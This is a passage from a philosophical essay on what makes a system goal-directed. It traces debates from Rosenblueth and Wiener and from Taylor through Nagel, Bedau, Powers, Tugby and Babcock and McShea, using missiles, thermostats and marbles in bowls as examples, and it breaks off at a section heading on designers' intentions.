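The 1943 definition of purpose had to be broad to cover both torpedoes and cats. The philosopher Richard Taylor argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that it also covered many things nobody would call purposeful. Rosenblueth and Wiener answered him in the journal *Philosophy of Science* the same year, and he responded. If Taylor was right, the missile may still be intrinsically purposeful in the 1943 sense, but this would hardly distinguish it from a pendulum.

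### The exchange of 1950

Some of Taylor's complaints concerned wording. Rosenblueth and colleagues had counted any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings as behaviour. Taylor pointed out that, by this definition, a still object behaves if other things move around it. He also noticed that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", the relation that a purposeful thing finally reaches with its goal. In the ordinary sense, a correlation is just a mutual relationship, so a stone that rolls down a hill and comes to rest against a wall seems to meet the requirement.

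Nahas reports two counterexamples that Taylor made by altering machines the 1943 paper had called purposeless. A roulette wheel with a weight added to it favours one result. If a clock happens to break down at midnight on 1 January, its hands reach a final condition that coincides with the start of the year. By the 1943 definition, both machines are now intrinsically purposeful, even though the only changes were an added weight and a breakdown. Tugby notes that Taylor also used the example of a pendulum, which, when disturbed by a gust of wind, swings in smaller and smaller arcs until it hangs at its lowest point again.

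The clock is the easiest of these to exclude. Its hands stop at midnight only by luck. If the clock had been an hour slow, the same worn part would have given way with the hands at eleven. A definition can exclude it by requiring that the thing would still have reached its end state in somewhat different circumstances. The 1943 paper's narrower class of "teleological" behaviour already left the clock out, since nothing about midnight controls its hands. The pendulum is harder to exclude because it would have returned to its lowest point from either side, after a weak or strong gust.

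The 1943 paper could have excluded the pendulum as passive, since the pendulum gets its energy from the gust. But Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, gave up that defence by allowing passive behaviour to be purposeful. Their examples, according to Nahas, were the movements of a compass and a weighted roulette wheel. Tugby adds that they thought one thing could be more goal-directed than another. So they accepted Taylor's wheel as a simple case of purpose rather than a counterexample. Accepting the compass is not absurd, because its needle swings back to north whichever way a walker turns the compass, much as a missile swings back towards an aircraft that has turned.

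Rosenblueth and Wiener kept the behaviouristic method. They insisted that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act", not from the structure of the thing that acts, and they accepted that a weapon could therefore have a goal its designers never intended. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes an example from their reply, in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. It would make little difference to the man, who should in either case expect the car to swing left if he jumps left.

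In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that Rosenblueth and Wiener had cleared up some difficulties but thought that fundamental questions remained. They had complained that he never said what he took purpose to be, so he explained it in terms of an agent's beliefs and desires. He used both words broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, Taylor was willing to say that the man had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes, and he raised the problem of goals that do not exist.

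On Taylor's account, the human driver has a purpose because the driver wants to hit the man and believes that steering this way will do it. The compass and the pendulum have none, and neither does the self-steering car, unless someone credits its controls with beliefs and desires. These verdicts may be correct, but they treat the car and the pendulum alike. The car seems to have something the pendulum lacks, even if it isn't a mind. Several philosophers tried to say what that is without using mental terms.

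### Plasticity and persistence

Tugby traces the most influential attempt from Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and other philosophers writing in the 1940s and 1950s to Ernest Nagel, who published his version in 1961 and later revised it. In *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, Simon (1976) counts all three among those who tried to show that science could replace terms like "goal" and "purpose" with terms that involve no ends. To do so, they had to describe a pattern of behaviour that distinguishes goal-directed things from everything else.

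Some philosophers have described goal-directed behaviour using two ideas, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if it changes its behaviour to make up for disturbances that would otherwise have kept it from that end. A heat-seeking missile is plastic because it can reach an aircraft from behind or from one side, and persistent because it steers back after a gust knocks it off course. For Braithwaite, different starting points could include different surroundings as well as different positions in the same surroundings.

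An observer can test for plasticity and persistence by changing the conditions and watching what the system does, so the repair still keeps to the behaviouristic method. It also excludes the clock that stops at midnight.

Nagel defined goal-directedness more formally, for a system S in an environment E with a goal state G that is distinctive of S and not just a state it happens to fall into. A *primary variation* is a change in E, or in a part of S that affects whether S is in G, that would take S out of G if nothing else changed. S is goal-directed towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, its parts change in a way that keeps S in G or moves it back towards G.

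A steam engine with a Watt governor shows the steps. The governor has two weighted arms that spin with the engine and rise as it speeds up. As they rise, they narrow the valve that lets in steam. Suppose that G is running at about 100 turns a minute, and that the load on the engine suddenly becomes lighter:

- heavy load, wide valve: the engine is in G
- light load, wide valve: the engine speeds up and leaves G
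- light load, narrower valve: the engine is back in G, or close to it

The change from the first line to the second is the primary variation, and the change from the second to the third is the compensation. Nagel allowed that systems can be more or less goal-directed, depending on the range of primary variations they can compensate for. An engine whose governor compensates only for small changes in load would be less goal-directed than one whose governor also compensates for large ones.

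Requiring G to be "distinctive" of the system may make the account depend on purposes again. A steam engine has many stable features, including a fairly steady temperature in its boiler house. An engineer would pick out the steady speed as distinctive because the owner wants a steady speed. If that is the only reason for picking it out, Taylor's doubt about inanimate goals applies to Nagel as well. Nagel could reply that the engine has parts that work to restore its speed but none that work to restore the warmth of the boiler house, and that this is a fact about the engine, not its owner.

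### Where the ball drops out

A ball at the bottom of a bowl is plastic and persistent too. It rolls to the bottom from any point inside the rim, and if someone pushes it up the side, it rolls back. Nagel did not want to count it as goal-directed, so he added a condition that goes back to Sommerhoff. The variables must be independent, or "orthogonal", which means that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

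Near the bottom of a round bowl, the pull that returns the ball is roughly

pull towards the bottom = weight of the ball × distance from the bottom ÷ radius of the curve

If the radius is 20 centimetres and the ball is 2 centimetres from the bottom, the pull is a tenth of the ball's weight. At 4 centimetres it is a fifth. The laws of mechanics allow only one value for the pull at each distance, so no one can move the ball up the side while the pull stays at zero. The ball therefore has no equivalent of the middle step in the engine example, where the load has changed but the valve is still wide.

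According to Nagel, the engine meets the condition because no law of nature by itself ties the spread of the governor's arms to the engine's speed. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any position. The same is true of the missile. If someone cuts the wire between its sensor and its fins, the fins can be at any angle for any sensor reading.

| | Ball in a bowl | Engine with governor | Heat-seeking missile |
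|---|---|---|---|
| Goal state | at rest at the bottom | running at the set speed | on course to meet the aircraft |
| Disturbance | a flick of the finger | a lighter load | the aircraft turns |
| Compensation | the slope pulls the ball back | the arms rise and the valve narrows | the fins turn |
| Plastic and persistent? | yes | yes | yes |
| Independent variables? | no, position settles the pull | yes, if someone disconnects the governor | yes, if someone cuts the wire to the fins |

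The last row tests the engine and the missile while they are disconnected, when neither is compensating for anything, so this may be a worse place to draw the line than it looks. In a working engine, the position of the governor's arms depends on the engine's speed, which is why the governor is useful.

### Pendulums with extra parts

In *Goal-Directed Systems and the Good* (1992), Mark Bedau argues that no version of the independence condition separates goal-directed systems from pendulums and marbles in bowls. Nagel's wording leaves unclear which variables have to be independent, so Bedau considers each possible interpretation, in several cases modifying a pendulum so that it meets the condition.

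Suppose a purposeful system must depend on at least two independent variables of any kind. A pendulum hung from a rubber band meets this requirement, because its length varies with the local temperature, which is independent of the strength of gravity. So does a pendulum hung from a drifting balloon, since gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. Bedau points out that most real pendulums meet it too, because things like air resistance affect them, and only idealised pendulums fail it.

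Perhaps, then, a goal-directed system needs two independent forces that restore it to its goal state. Bedau's standard example, which he takes from Nagel, appears to meet this requirement. It is the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water. If the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also has two restoring forces, gravity and magnetism. Requiring the forces to be coordinated would exclude the pendulum, but according to Bedau the kidneys and muscles are not coordinated either, because each responds separately to the water in the blood.

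The most natural interpretation of Nagel's condition is that the disturbance must be independent of the response, as in the table above. Taken literally, this excludes the pendulum and the ball, but it also excludes any working goal-directed system, because such a system compensates by making its response depend on the disturbance. After the philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticised him, Nagel revised the condition to require that disturbance and response be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. The governor meets this condition because speed and steam are linked only while the governor is connected.

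Bedau replies that the marble passes too. If someone smashes the bowl or slices off its sides, the marble no longer rolls back, so its return depends on how the system is put together and not just on laws of nature.

This reply is weaker than his others. Disconnecting the governor leaves the engine and the arms intact, and each can then vary without the other. Smashing the bowl removes the slope that did the restoring and leaves no separate part whose state could vary. But the revised condition admits other systems that few people would call goal-directed. When heavy rain raises a lake, more water runs out through its outlet, and the level falls back. If somebody dammed the outlet and filled the channel below from another stream, any level in the lake would be compatible with any flow in the channel. By this test, the lake resembles the governor more than the bowl. Nagel did not want this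 result, though Tugby, who suggests that the water cycle might well be goal-directed, may not mind it.

One last suggestion is that the causal connection between disturbance and response must not be too simple or direct. Bedau answers with a pendulum that has a rubber band, a balloon and an electromagnet, hangs from another pendulum, and swings in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These connections are very indirect, but the pendulum still isn't trying to do anything. The example shows that complexity alone is not enough for purpose. It doesn't rule out that some arrangement of parts could be enough, because the extra machinery only disturbs the pendulum or adds to the forces on it. None of it detects where the bob is and acts to bring it back.

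### What counts as feedback?

A more direct repair is to require negative feedback, which people usually understand as detecting an error and acting on it. Tugby thinks this condition and Nagel's go together, with feedback as a mechanism that makes Nagel's variables independent in the right way. He also thinks requiring feedback clearly excludes pendulums and balls in bowls.

Whether the feedback account counts too many things as purposeful depends on what feedback is. In *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, Wimsatt (1970) observed that Taylor and other critics had attacked the 1943 paper for ignoring what goes on inside a system and for using the word "teleological", but had hardly examined feedback itself. Both sides accepted the concept "on more or less intuitive grounds". Taylor had restated it to say that negative feedback controls an object when the effects of its behaviour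 act back on it, indirectly, to oppose whatever it is doing. A ball rolling up the side of a bowl reaches a steeper part of the slope, which pushes back harder, so by Taylor's definition the ball is under feedback control unless "indirectly" excludes this case.

Mathematics does not remove the problem. For small movements, one equation can describe both the ball and a motor that brings a dial back to zero:

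acceleration = −k × displacement − c × velocity

For the ball, k depends on gravity and the curve of the bowl, and c depends on friction. For the motor, an engineer can set k and c by adjusting a circuit. In both cases, one can draw the equation as a loop in which the displacement returns with a minus sign and reduces itself. But one can't tell from the equation whether the system contains anything that measures the displacement. This is a difficulty for the 1943 paper, whose definition of feedback, as Nahas notes, leaves out internal structure.

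A definition of feedback has to mention parts if it is to exclude the ball. It could require a detector whose state varies with the error, and a separate power supply that the detector controls. A heat-seeking missile meets this definition. The infrared radiation that reaches its sensor is far too weak to push the missile, but it changes a signal, and the missile uses its own power to move the fins. The governor also meets it, since its arms respond to the speed and control a much more powerful flow of steam. The ball does not, because the force that varies with its displacement also returns it. Similarly, the lake does not, because the extra water that raises its level also drives the extra outflow.

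The same requirement excludes the compass. The Earth's magnetic field turns the needle directly, rather than providing a signal that the needle uses to correct its own direction. Rosenblueth and Wiener had accepted the compass because they looked only at how it behaves, which gave them no obvious reason to exclude it.

### Accepting the ball

Tugby wonders whether philosophers needed to exclude the ball. If one system can be more goal-directed than another, they could say that the ball is goal-directed to a very low degree. It rolls back only within the bowl, and if someone puts it on the floor, it stays there. The missile can correct its course in a much wider range of circumstances. The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock have developed views of this kind more recently.

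Nagel thought that this would make the concept useless, because it would apply to nearly every process in which some equilibrium is restored, and so "would not be differentiating". But if goal-directedness comes in degrees, the concept can still be useful, as long as we can compare those degrees. Doctors learn something by taking a patient's temperature, even though every object has one.

If a system's degree of purposefulness depends on how large a displacement it can correct, a boulder in a broad valley might count as more purposeful than a missile. The boulder may roll back to the bottom from hundreds of metres away on any side, while the missile loses its target if the aircraft leaves its sensor's view. One could avoid this result by counting the kinds of disturbance a system can handle instead of measuring their size, but then somebody has to decide whether a left turn and a right turn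 by the aircraft are two kinds or one.

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of creature-like patterns in a computer simulation called Lenia, takes up the same problem. The paper starts from a proposal by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen that uses attractors, the states or patterns of states that systems settle into. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. For the ball, the attractor is rest at the bottom and the basin covers the inside of the bowl. Heylighen treats a system as goal-directed to the extent that disturbances do not push it out of its basin, and he derives plasticity and persistence from this. He excludes the ball by considering only systems far from equilibrium, which need a continuing supply of energy, as a candle flame does.

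*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* suggests instead classifying systems by the complexity of their attractors and basins. This would put people, Lenia's creatures and the ball in the bowl on one scale. It could also explain why the boulder scores lower than the missile, since the valley is a large but simple basin. The paper leaves open whether the shape of a system's basins is enough for a general measure of goal-directedness.

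If Rosenblueth and Wiener accept that a marble in a bowl is purposeful, they can go on identifying purpose from behaviour alone, and the missile's goal can still be intrinsic in the structural sense. The purposeful system would have to be the marble and bowl together, because a marble on its own has no tendency to go to any particular place. But if that system's goal is intrinsic in the same sense as the missile's, calling the missile's goal intrinsic is much less interesting. Someone who says that the missile has a purpose of its own presumably means more than that.

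Bedau rejects another way to avoid counting every marble, which is to count only systems whose end states interest people. There are surely organisms that nobody will ever discover, and they have goals even though no one is interested in them. A marble also doesn't become goal-directed when someone starts to care whether it returns to the bottom of its bowl. On this approach, the missile would have no purpose of its own, since whether it had a goal would depend on people's interest in it.

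### Looking inside

Engineers sometimes build a tray that keeps a ball in the middle. A camera or a touch-sensitive surface detects the ball's position, and motors tilt the tray to roll it back. An engineer could program the tray to return the ball with the same force as a bowl would at each distance from the centre. To someone who could see only the ball, the tray and the bowl would look the same.

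Nagel's condition distinguishes the ball on the motorised tray from the ball in the bowl. If someone unplugs the tray's motors, the ball can be anywhere while the tray is at any angle, whereas the ball's position in the bowl always determines the slope beneath it. The requirement for a detector and a separate source of power also groups the tray with the missile and the bowl with the pendulum. But Rosenblueth and Wiener could not draw this distinction while insisting that purpose be recognisable from a thing's behaviour and not from its structure. They would have to either examine the structure or count the bowl as just as purposeful as the tray.

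Conditions on mechanism therefore make the goal more clearly the missile's own in the structural sense, because whether the missile is goal-directed depends on how its parts detect and correct errors, not on an observer's interest in the result. Outward behaviour then becomes only evidence of a goal, and sometimes misleading evidence. This drawback seems acceptable, since the missile responds to the aircraft as it does only because of its parts. However, these conditions do not show that the goal is independent of the missile's designers or that the missile has anything to gain by reaching it.

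Bedau thinks that even the best account of the mechanism would leave out whether the behaviour benefits anyone. He argues that a pendulum or marble lacks a goal because its behaviour does no one any good. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance with an organ like a marble in a bowl, and people who use a marble in a bowl to check how stable a surface is. The marble rolls exactly as before, but its rolling now benefits someone, and Bedau thinks it has become part of a goal-directed system. A governor qualifies because it benefits the people who use the engine. Bedau offers benefit as a necessary condition, not a complete definition, and he allows that the condition may be met if someone only believes or intends that the behaviour will be of value.

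If Bedau is right, the missile's goal is not wholly intrinsic even in the structural sense, because the missile could not have it unless hitting the aircraft was, or seemed, worthwhile to somebody. On his view, a torpedo that formed by chance and was of no use to anyone would steer towards ships without having any goal. But his marble examples do not quite establish this. When people use a marble to test a surface, the marble acquires a function, as a coat peg does, but the goal of finding out whether the surface is stable belongs to the people. Bedau describes the marble as contributing to the goals of a larger system. Benefit may therefore explain how a marble acquires a function without being necessary for a torpedo to have the goal of hitting a ship.

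## What is the goal when the missile misses?

Under the 1943 definition, a missile's goal is a final condition that the missile reaches. This makes the goal easy to identify when the missile hits its target, but missiles often miss. One that runs out of speed ends up on the seabed, which is a final condition of a sort, but nobody thinks the seabed was its goal.

The philosopher Lowell Nissen called this the problem of goal failure. A system may fail to reach a goal that exists, or the goal may not exist at all. Taylor had already raised the second difficulty in his 1950 rejoinder. Tugby's example is scientists searching for a chemical element that does not exist. There can't be several routes to a non-existent element, so it is hard to see how their search could be plastic. Requiring negative feedback makes the problem worse, because if feedback means correcting one's course by signals from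 the goal, the element can't supply any.

One can reply that a system only has to be directed at its goal, not reach it. But then something other than the outcome must determine what the goal was. Tugby describes his baby son crying at night while his parents sleep. The baby may have wanted milk, a game or a cuddle, and since nobody came, nothing that happened afterwards shows which.

Most people would say that there was an answer and that the parents missed it. Someone who thinks that having a goal is just behaving in a certain way can't say this so easily, because the crying fits all three answers. This is the problem of underdetermination. For such a person, it is more than ignorance, since there seems to be no further fact to know.

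### The aircraft and the flare

Suppose a heat-seeking missile is closing on an enemy aircraft. The aircraft releases a flare, and the missile follows the flare instead and falls into the sea. The missile's goal could have been to hit a hot source, an aircraft or an enemy aircraft. Until the flare appeared, it would have followed the same path with any of these goals.

Other situations separate them. The table gives what a missile would do if it had each goal and always did what the goal required.

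| Goal | Meets a flare | Meets an enemy glider, which has no engine | Meets a friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hot source | follows it | ignores it | follows it |
| An aircraft | ignores it | follows it | follows it |
| An enemy aircraft | ignores it | follows it | ignores it |

A simple heat-seeking missile follows the flare, ignores the glider and follows the friendly jet, which matches the top row of the table exactly. This match doesn't settle what the missile's goal is, because the table assumes that the missile never fails, even though it can. A duck hunter who fires at a wooden decoy still wants a duck, but a record of only what the hunter fired at in poor light would not distinguish ducks from decoys. In the same way, one can describe the missile as seeking aircraft but detecting them poorly.

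We have more behaviour to go on with the hunter, though. A hunter who finds out that the duck is wooden stops shooting at it and looks for another. If a missile followed a flare for a while, then broke off and went back to the aircraft, that would be some evidence that following the flare had been a mistake by the missile's own standards. But the simple missile follows the flare as steadily as it followed the aircraft, and it would follow the next flare too. So its behaviour is better evidence that the goal is the hot source than that it is either kind of aircraft, though it doesn't strictly rule out the aircraft.

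If the goal was a hot source, the missile made no error, because it found one, even though this wasn't what the people who fired it wanted. If the goal was an aircraft, the missile did make an error. A missile that misses because of a jammed fin has failed to reach its goal, whichever of the three it was.

We can say that the missile itself erred only if it has a standard of its own. For living things, Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base such standards on how an organism maintains itself. That might explain why a falcon that wears itself out chasing dummies has failed by its own standard, but a missile does not maintain itself. If the designers' intentions set the standard instead, the goal was presumably an enemy aircraft. Several philosophers have tried to find an answer that doesn't depend on designers.

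### What the missile would have done

A missile that misses the aircraft might have hit it if things had gone differently. Perhaps a system's goal depends on such counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. Nagel sometimes stated his account this way, describing what the kidneys and muscles would have done if the blood had held more or less water.

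The standard test case comes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. A dog shut in a cave paws at the door, and nobody ever opens it. It seems natural to say that the dog's goal is to get out, because if the door had opened, the dog would have left.

Nissen objected that this may not be true. As Tugby reads the objection, it might be freezing outside, so when the door opens, the dog feels the cold on its nose and decides to stay in. The dog was still pawing to get out, but the counterfactual implies otherwise.

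Adding the condition that the dog would have left if the door had opened and its goal had not changed uses the idea of a goal to explain what a goal is. Saying that the dog would have left in ideal conditions is no better. The list of such conditions would be endless, and a condition seems to count as ideal only if it doesn't change or frustrate the dog's goal, so one would have to know the goal before drawing up the list.

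The flare example involves the same circularity. The missile would have hit the aircraft if nothing had interfered, but the flare counts as interference only if the missile's goal was to reach the aircraft. If its goal was to reach a hot source, the flare provided one, and we could equally say that the aircraft had been interfering by flying away.

Tugby also questions what makes these counterfactuals true. If the dog would go through the door because it wants to get out, its goal explains the counterfactual, so the counterfactual can't explain the goal. This is a good point about dogs but a weaker one about missiles. An engineer with the circuit diagram could work out what a missile would do in any number of situations, including when it meets a flare, without asking what the missile was for. But a list of those behaviours wouldn't show which ones were failures.

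### A set point inside the device

The philosopher Fred Adams proposed in 1979 that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. As Tugby explains, Adams thought that the feedback comes from this representation and not from the goal itself. In a thermostat, the position of the dial could represent the temperature to be reached. If someone turns the dial to 22 degrees on a bitter night and the heater can only get the room to 17, the dial still shows that the goal was 22. Since a representation can be of something that doesn't exist, as a drawing of a unicorn is, the proposal could also explain searches for things that aren't there.

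In Adams's proposal, "represent" must have a fairly modest sense that doesn't require a mind. According to *Goal attributions in biology*, researchers who study animal minds often reserve "goal-directed behaviour" for behaviour that results from a mental representation of a goal. A thermostat would fail that test because it has no mind. The thermostat must also contain the representation itself, because if the representation depended on people reading the dial, the goal would depend on them too.

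Critics doubt that representation can explain the missile's goal. To represent something is already to be directed at it, so the proposal may be explaining one kind of directedness by another. Philosophers call the property of being about or directed at something "intentionality", and it is not clear that anyone can explain it without mentioning goals. Woodfield thought that talk of representation in such simple machines was just a metaphor taken from minds. One reply is that intentionality isn't limited to minds. The philosopher George Molnar held that even an electron's charge has a physical form of it. Few have followed him, partly because a thought can be about an aircraft without tending to cause anything, whereas the missile's directedness is a tendency to get somewhere.

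A less ambitious version of Adams's idea avoids most of these problems. Suppose the scale on a thermostat's dial is slightly wrong, so that when someone sets it to 20, the heater keeps the room at 22. If the scale fell off, the heater would still keep the room at 22, because the dial's position determines the temperature at which the thermostat stops correcting. The printed number matters only to people. The dial's position can determine that temperature even if the room never reaches it, and one can discover this without calling the dial a representation of anything.

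But the dial's position does not distinguish between goals that share the same setting. If someone puts a lamp beside the thermostat's sensor, the heater switches off and the room goes cold. The thermostat may have failed to keep the room at 22 degrees, or it may have succeeded in keeping its sensor at 22. The dial is in the same position on either description, so the thermostat raises the same problem as the missile that follows a flare.

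A more detailed representation might not help either. A police poster with a photograph of a wanted man fits his identical twin just as well. The poster is about the wanted man because the police took his photograph and put it up to find him, and the photograph shows neither fact. If a machine contained a perfect picture of an aircraft, someone could still ask why it was a picture of an aircraft and not of something else that looks like one.

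### Controlling what the system senses

In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, the engineer William T. Powers (1978) based a theory of behaviour on the set point, which he called the reference signal. A control system compares what it senses with this signal and acts to reduce the difference. He argued that such a system therefore controls what it senses rather than what it does.

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, gives the example of a car's cruise control set to 65 miles per hour. If the car reaches 70, the device subtracts 70 from 65, gets −5 and reduces the fuel. It senses only the car's speed, not hills, headwinds or a heavy trailer, and adjusts the fuel to keep the speed near 65. So a driver can predict how long a journey at that speed will take but not how much fuel it will use.

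Powers wrote that what an organism senses is the sum of two effects, one from its own actions and one from everything else, which he called the disturbance. How well a control system cancels the disturbance depends on its loop gain. This is the factor by which a small change in the sensed quantity comes back after one trip round the loop, and it is negative if it comes back as an opposing change. When the system has settled,

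remaining error = effect of the disturbance ÷ (1 − loop gain)

Powers estimated a loop gain of at least −30 for practised people in his experiments. At a gain of −30, a disturbance that would have moved a mark on a screen by 31 millimetres leaves it only 31 ÷ (1 + 30) = 1 millimetre out of place.

A control system's visible behaviour can be a poor guide to what it is controlling. Powers gives the example of a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head, so it must turn its head to follow a passing insect. The head's movement closely matches the insect's, mostly because only one way of turning the head keeps the image still on the retina. An observer might nevertheless think the match shows how the bird's nervous system works. Likewise, an observer watching a missile's winding path learns more about the aircraft's turns than about the missile.

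Powers thought a reference signal in a living thing is what people call a purpose. He believed psychologists had overlooked it partly because a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* labelled the signal "input", which to a psychologist means a stimulus reaching the senses. Engineers use the label because somebody outside the machine usually sets the signal, as a driver does by pressing a button. Nobody can set the driver's own reference signal that way. If a passenger asks the driver to slow down, the driver may speed up to annoy the passenger.

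### Four cursors and one handle

Powers also had a method for finding out what a system controls. The observer guesses which quantity the system controls, disturbs it, and works out how much it should change if nothing opposes the disturbance. If it changes much less than that, the system may be controlling it. The observer then stops the system from sensing the quantity. If the system was controlling it, control should break down.

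In one demonstration, a practised subject sat at a screen showing four cursors, each a short bar of light, side by side. A computer pushed each one up and down at random, independently of the others. The subject had a single handle that moved all four cursors by the same amount, the first and third in the opposite direction from the second and fourth. Powers asked the subject to choose one cursor and hold it steady. The chosen cursor stayed where it was while the other three wandered.

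He measured this with a stability factor, which is zero when a cursor varies as much as expected if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated, and negative when it varies less. For cursors the subject wasn't controlling, the factor was between +1 and −1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. In similar experiments with only one cursor on the screen, it was typically between −4 and −9 for a controlled cursor. The subject lost control of the chosen cursor when Powers covered it with a strip of cardboard, but covering any of the others made no difference.

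This test reveals more than watching where something ends up. The subject could see all four cursors, and every movement of the handle affected all of them, yet the test identified the one the subject had chosen. But it depends on the observer's guesses about what is being controlled. In a further experiment, subjects controlled relations between the cursors, for example by keeping the first level with the fourth while both drifted. An observer who tested only the position of each cursor would have missed this. Powers counted 16 things that a subject could control with that one handle.

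The same method can be applied to the missile as a thought experiment. When the aircraft and the flare separate, the distance to the aircraft grows, and the missile does nothing to oppose this. When the flare drifts to one side, the missile turns after it. If its sensor is covered, the missile stops responding to either. Of the three candidates, then, the goal by this test is the hot source. If the missile steers to keep the line of sight from rotating, the quantity it controls is, more exactly, the sensed rotation of the line to the hot source, with a reference value of zero.

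On this account the missile made no error when it followed the flare. Powers explains why its users might still be disappointed. The designer of a useful control system has to make what it senses depend strictly on the effect the user wants, and protect it from every other influence. The flare was one such influence, and the missile went on controlling what it sensed even though this was no longer connected with the aircraft.

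The account gives a definite answer by placing the goal close to the sensor, but this leaves out the collision that people had in mind when they asked. Suppose that a missile is directly behind an aircraft that is flying straight and slightly faster. The line of sight doesn't rotate, so the missile perfectly controls the quantity it is built to control, but it never gets any nearer. By the standard of the reference signal, nothing has gone wrong, even though the missile has plainly missed.

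Powers would accept something similar about people, since he thinks that they too control what they perceive. But a mother who wants her child to be safe is aiming at the child's safety, not at a reassuring phone call. If she learns that the call was a hoax, she concludes that she never had what she wanted, even while she felt reassured. The simple missile cannot detect this sort of difference between how things seem and how they are.

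### Ends that belong to dispositions

Tugby's own solution relies on powers in the philosophical sense (unrelated to William Powers), meaning real dispositions such as fragility, which a glass has even if it never breaks. Tugby adopts the philosopher Kroll's view that to be a power is just to be directed at some end, and that this directedness can't be explained in simpler terms. When something activates a power, either the end comes about at once or a process begins that would lead to it if uninterrupted.

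Tugby reserves the word "goal" for complex systems whose powers are plastic and persistent, so an electron has no goal even though its charge is directed at certain effects. A missile in storage already has such a power in latent form, but it begins actively seeking a target only after launch.

On this view, a system can fail to reach its goal because interference can stop any power from producing its effect. Tugby cites Douglas Ehring's case of a bird that regularly fails to kill its prey because something gets in the way. The bird may still have the power to kill, and this power makes it true that it would succeed in other circumstances. What a system does or would do is therefore evidence of its goal rather than the goal itself.

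Tugby argues that a real power can point to an event that never happens, because the power is directed at a type of event, such as dissolving, and not at any particular case of it. He adds that types exist even if they have no examples, a view that goes back to Plato. This lets him allow for some impossible goals, such as that of a man in another of Ehring's cases who tries to accelerate a spaceship past the speed of light. He is less sure about someone trying to prove a false mathematical statement, because he doubts that there are types for what is logically impossible. Such goals might depend on intentions instead of powers.

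Readers who don't accept Plato's types can reject the theory for that reason, and some critics find directedness no clearer than the idea of a disposition it was meant to explain. But the flare is a problem even for someone who accepts the whole theory. Tugby says that a missile fooled by a decoy still had the goal of destroying its target, and that a system's goal is whatever its characteristic powers are directed at. The missile has a power to reach aircraft only because it has a power to reach hot things and most flying aircraft are hot. Kroll's test can't settle which of these powers is characteristic, because the flare interrupted the process if its end was reaching an aircraft, but completed it if its end was reaching something hot.

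A believer in powers can insist that there is a fact about what the missile's goal is, even if nobody can discover it. Underdetermination is then only a gap in people's knowledge. The available evidence still favours the hot source, though, for the same reasons as before. If the aircraft is the characteristic end because missiles are for hitting aircraft, then the goal depends on the designers' purposes, but Tugby hoped to keep it intrinsic to the missile.

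### Guidance from outside

All of these proposals place the goal in the missile, either in its dispositions or in its settings. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, think this is the wrong place to look. They develop a theory of McShea's on which a goal-directed thing is guided from outside by something larger, which they call a field. A field can be the light around a bulb, the chemical traces that lead a bacterium to food, or even a set of social conventions.

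Babcock and McShea give the example of a homing torpedo in the sound that spreads from a ship. The torpedo is persistent and plastic only while within the sound, so the sound field explains both features. The torpedo's electronics are necessary, but on their own they contain no information about where the ship is. Babcock and McShea therefore say that the parts inside supply the mechanism and the field supplies the guidance.

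Babcock and McShea think living things are also guided from outside. Young sunflowers follow the sun from east to west during the day, but they stop in a greenhouse with a fixed light. Babcock and McShea therefore drop Aristotle's contrast between natural things and artefacts, and apply his model for artefacts to everything. On their view, a missile and a falcon are alike because both are guided from outside. The directedness lies neither in the device nor in its designer.

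This theory describes what happened in the air well. The missile was in two overlapping fields of heat, and as the flare and the aircraft moved apart, the flare's field began to guide it. If the goal is the source of the guiding field, the missile's goal was first the aircraft and then the flare, and the change was not a mistake. A missile that runs out of speed behind an aircraft has that aircraft as its goal throughout, so the theory can explain ordinary misses, including the one that was a problem for the reference signal.

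The field account does less well with goals that don't exist. A missile fired into a cold, empty sky has no field to guide it, so on this account it isn't after anything. That may be right about a missile, but scientists looking for an element that doesn't exist do have a goal. Babcock and McShea could answer with their account of intentions, which they also treat as fields. Someone who means to buy bread may think about car keys or traffic, but the intention keeps bringing their thoughts back to the bread. Babcock and McShea suggest that an intention surrounds conscious thoughts much as an electric field surrounds a charged particle. They admit that neuroscientists know little about how intentions are built. It is also somewhat strained to describe an intention as a structure larger than the thoughts it guides.

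A field also can't by itself determine what an object in it will do. Two torpedoes could detect the sound of the same ship, and one could turn towards it while the other turns away. The sound gives both the same information about where the ship is. If one has the goal of reaching the ship and the other of avoiding it, the difference must come from something other than the sound.

Babcock and McShea discuss a similar case, an organism that moves towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another because a gene has switched. They say there may be two goal-directed systems. The light guides the organism, and some larger field in the organism's tissues probably guides the gene. They don't claim to give conditions that every goal-directed system must meet, so a single awkward case doesn't refute their account. But the torpedo has no tissues to set its switch. It turns towards the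 noise because an engineer connected two wires one way round and not the other, and the engineer did that to sink ships.

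## Do designers' intentions decide what a device is directed at?

Nobody disputes that an engineer who wires a torpedo to turn towards noise causes it to behave that way. A stronger claim is that the engineer's intention is part of what makes ships the torpedo's goal, so that the goal depends on the designer constitutively and not just causally. The best support for this claim comes from artefacts that pursue nothing, such as nutcrackers and staplers.

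### The case for intentions

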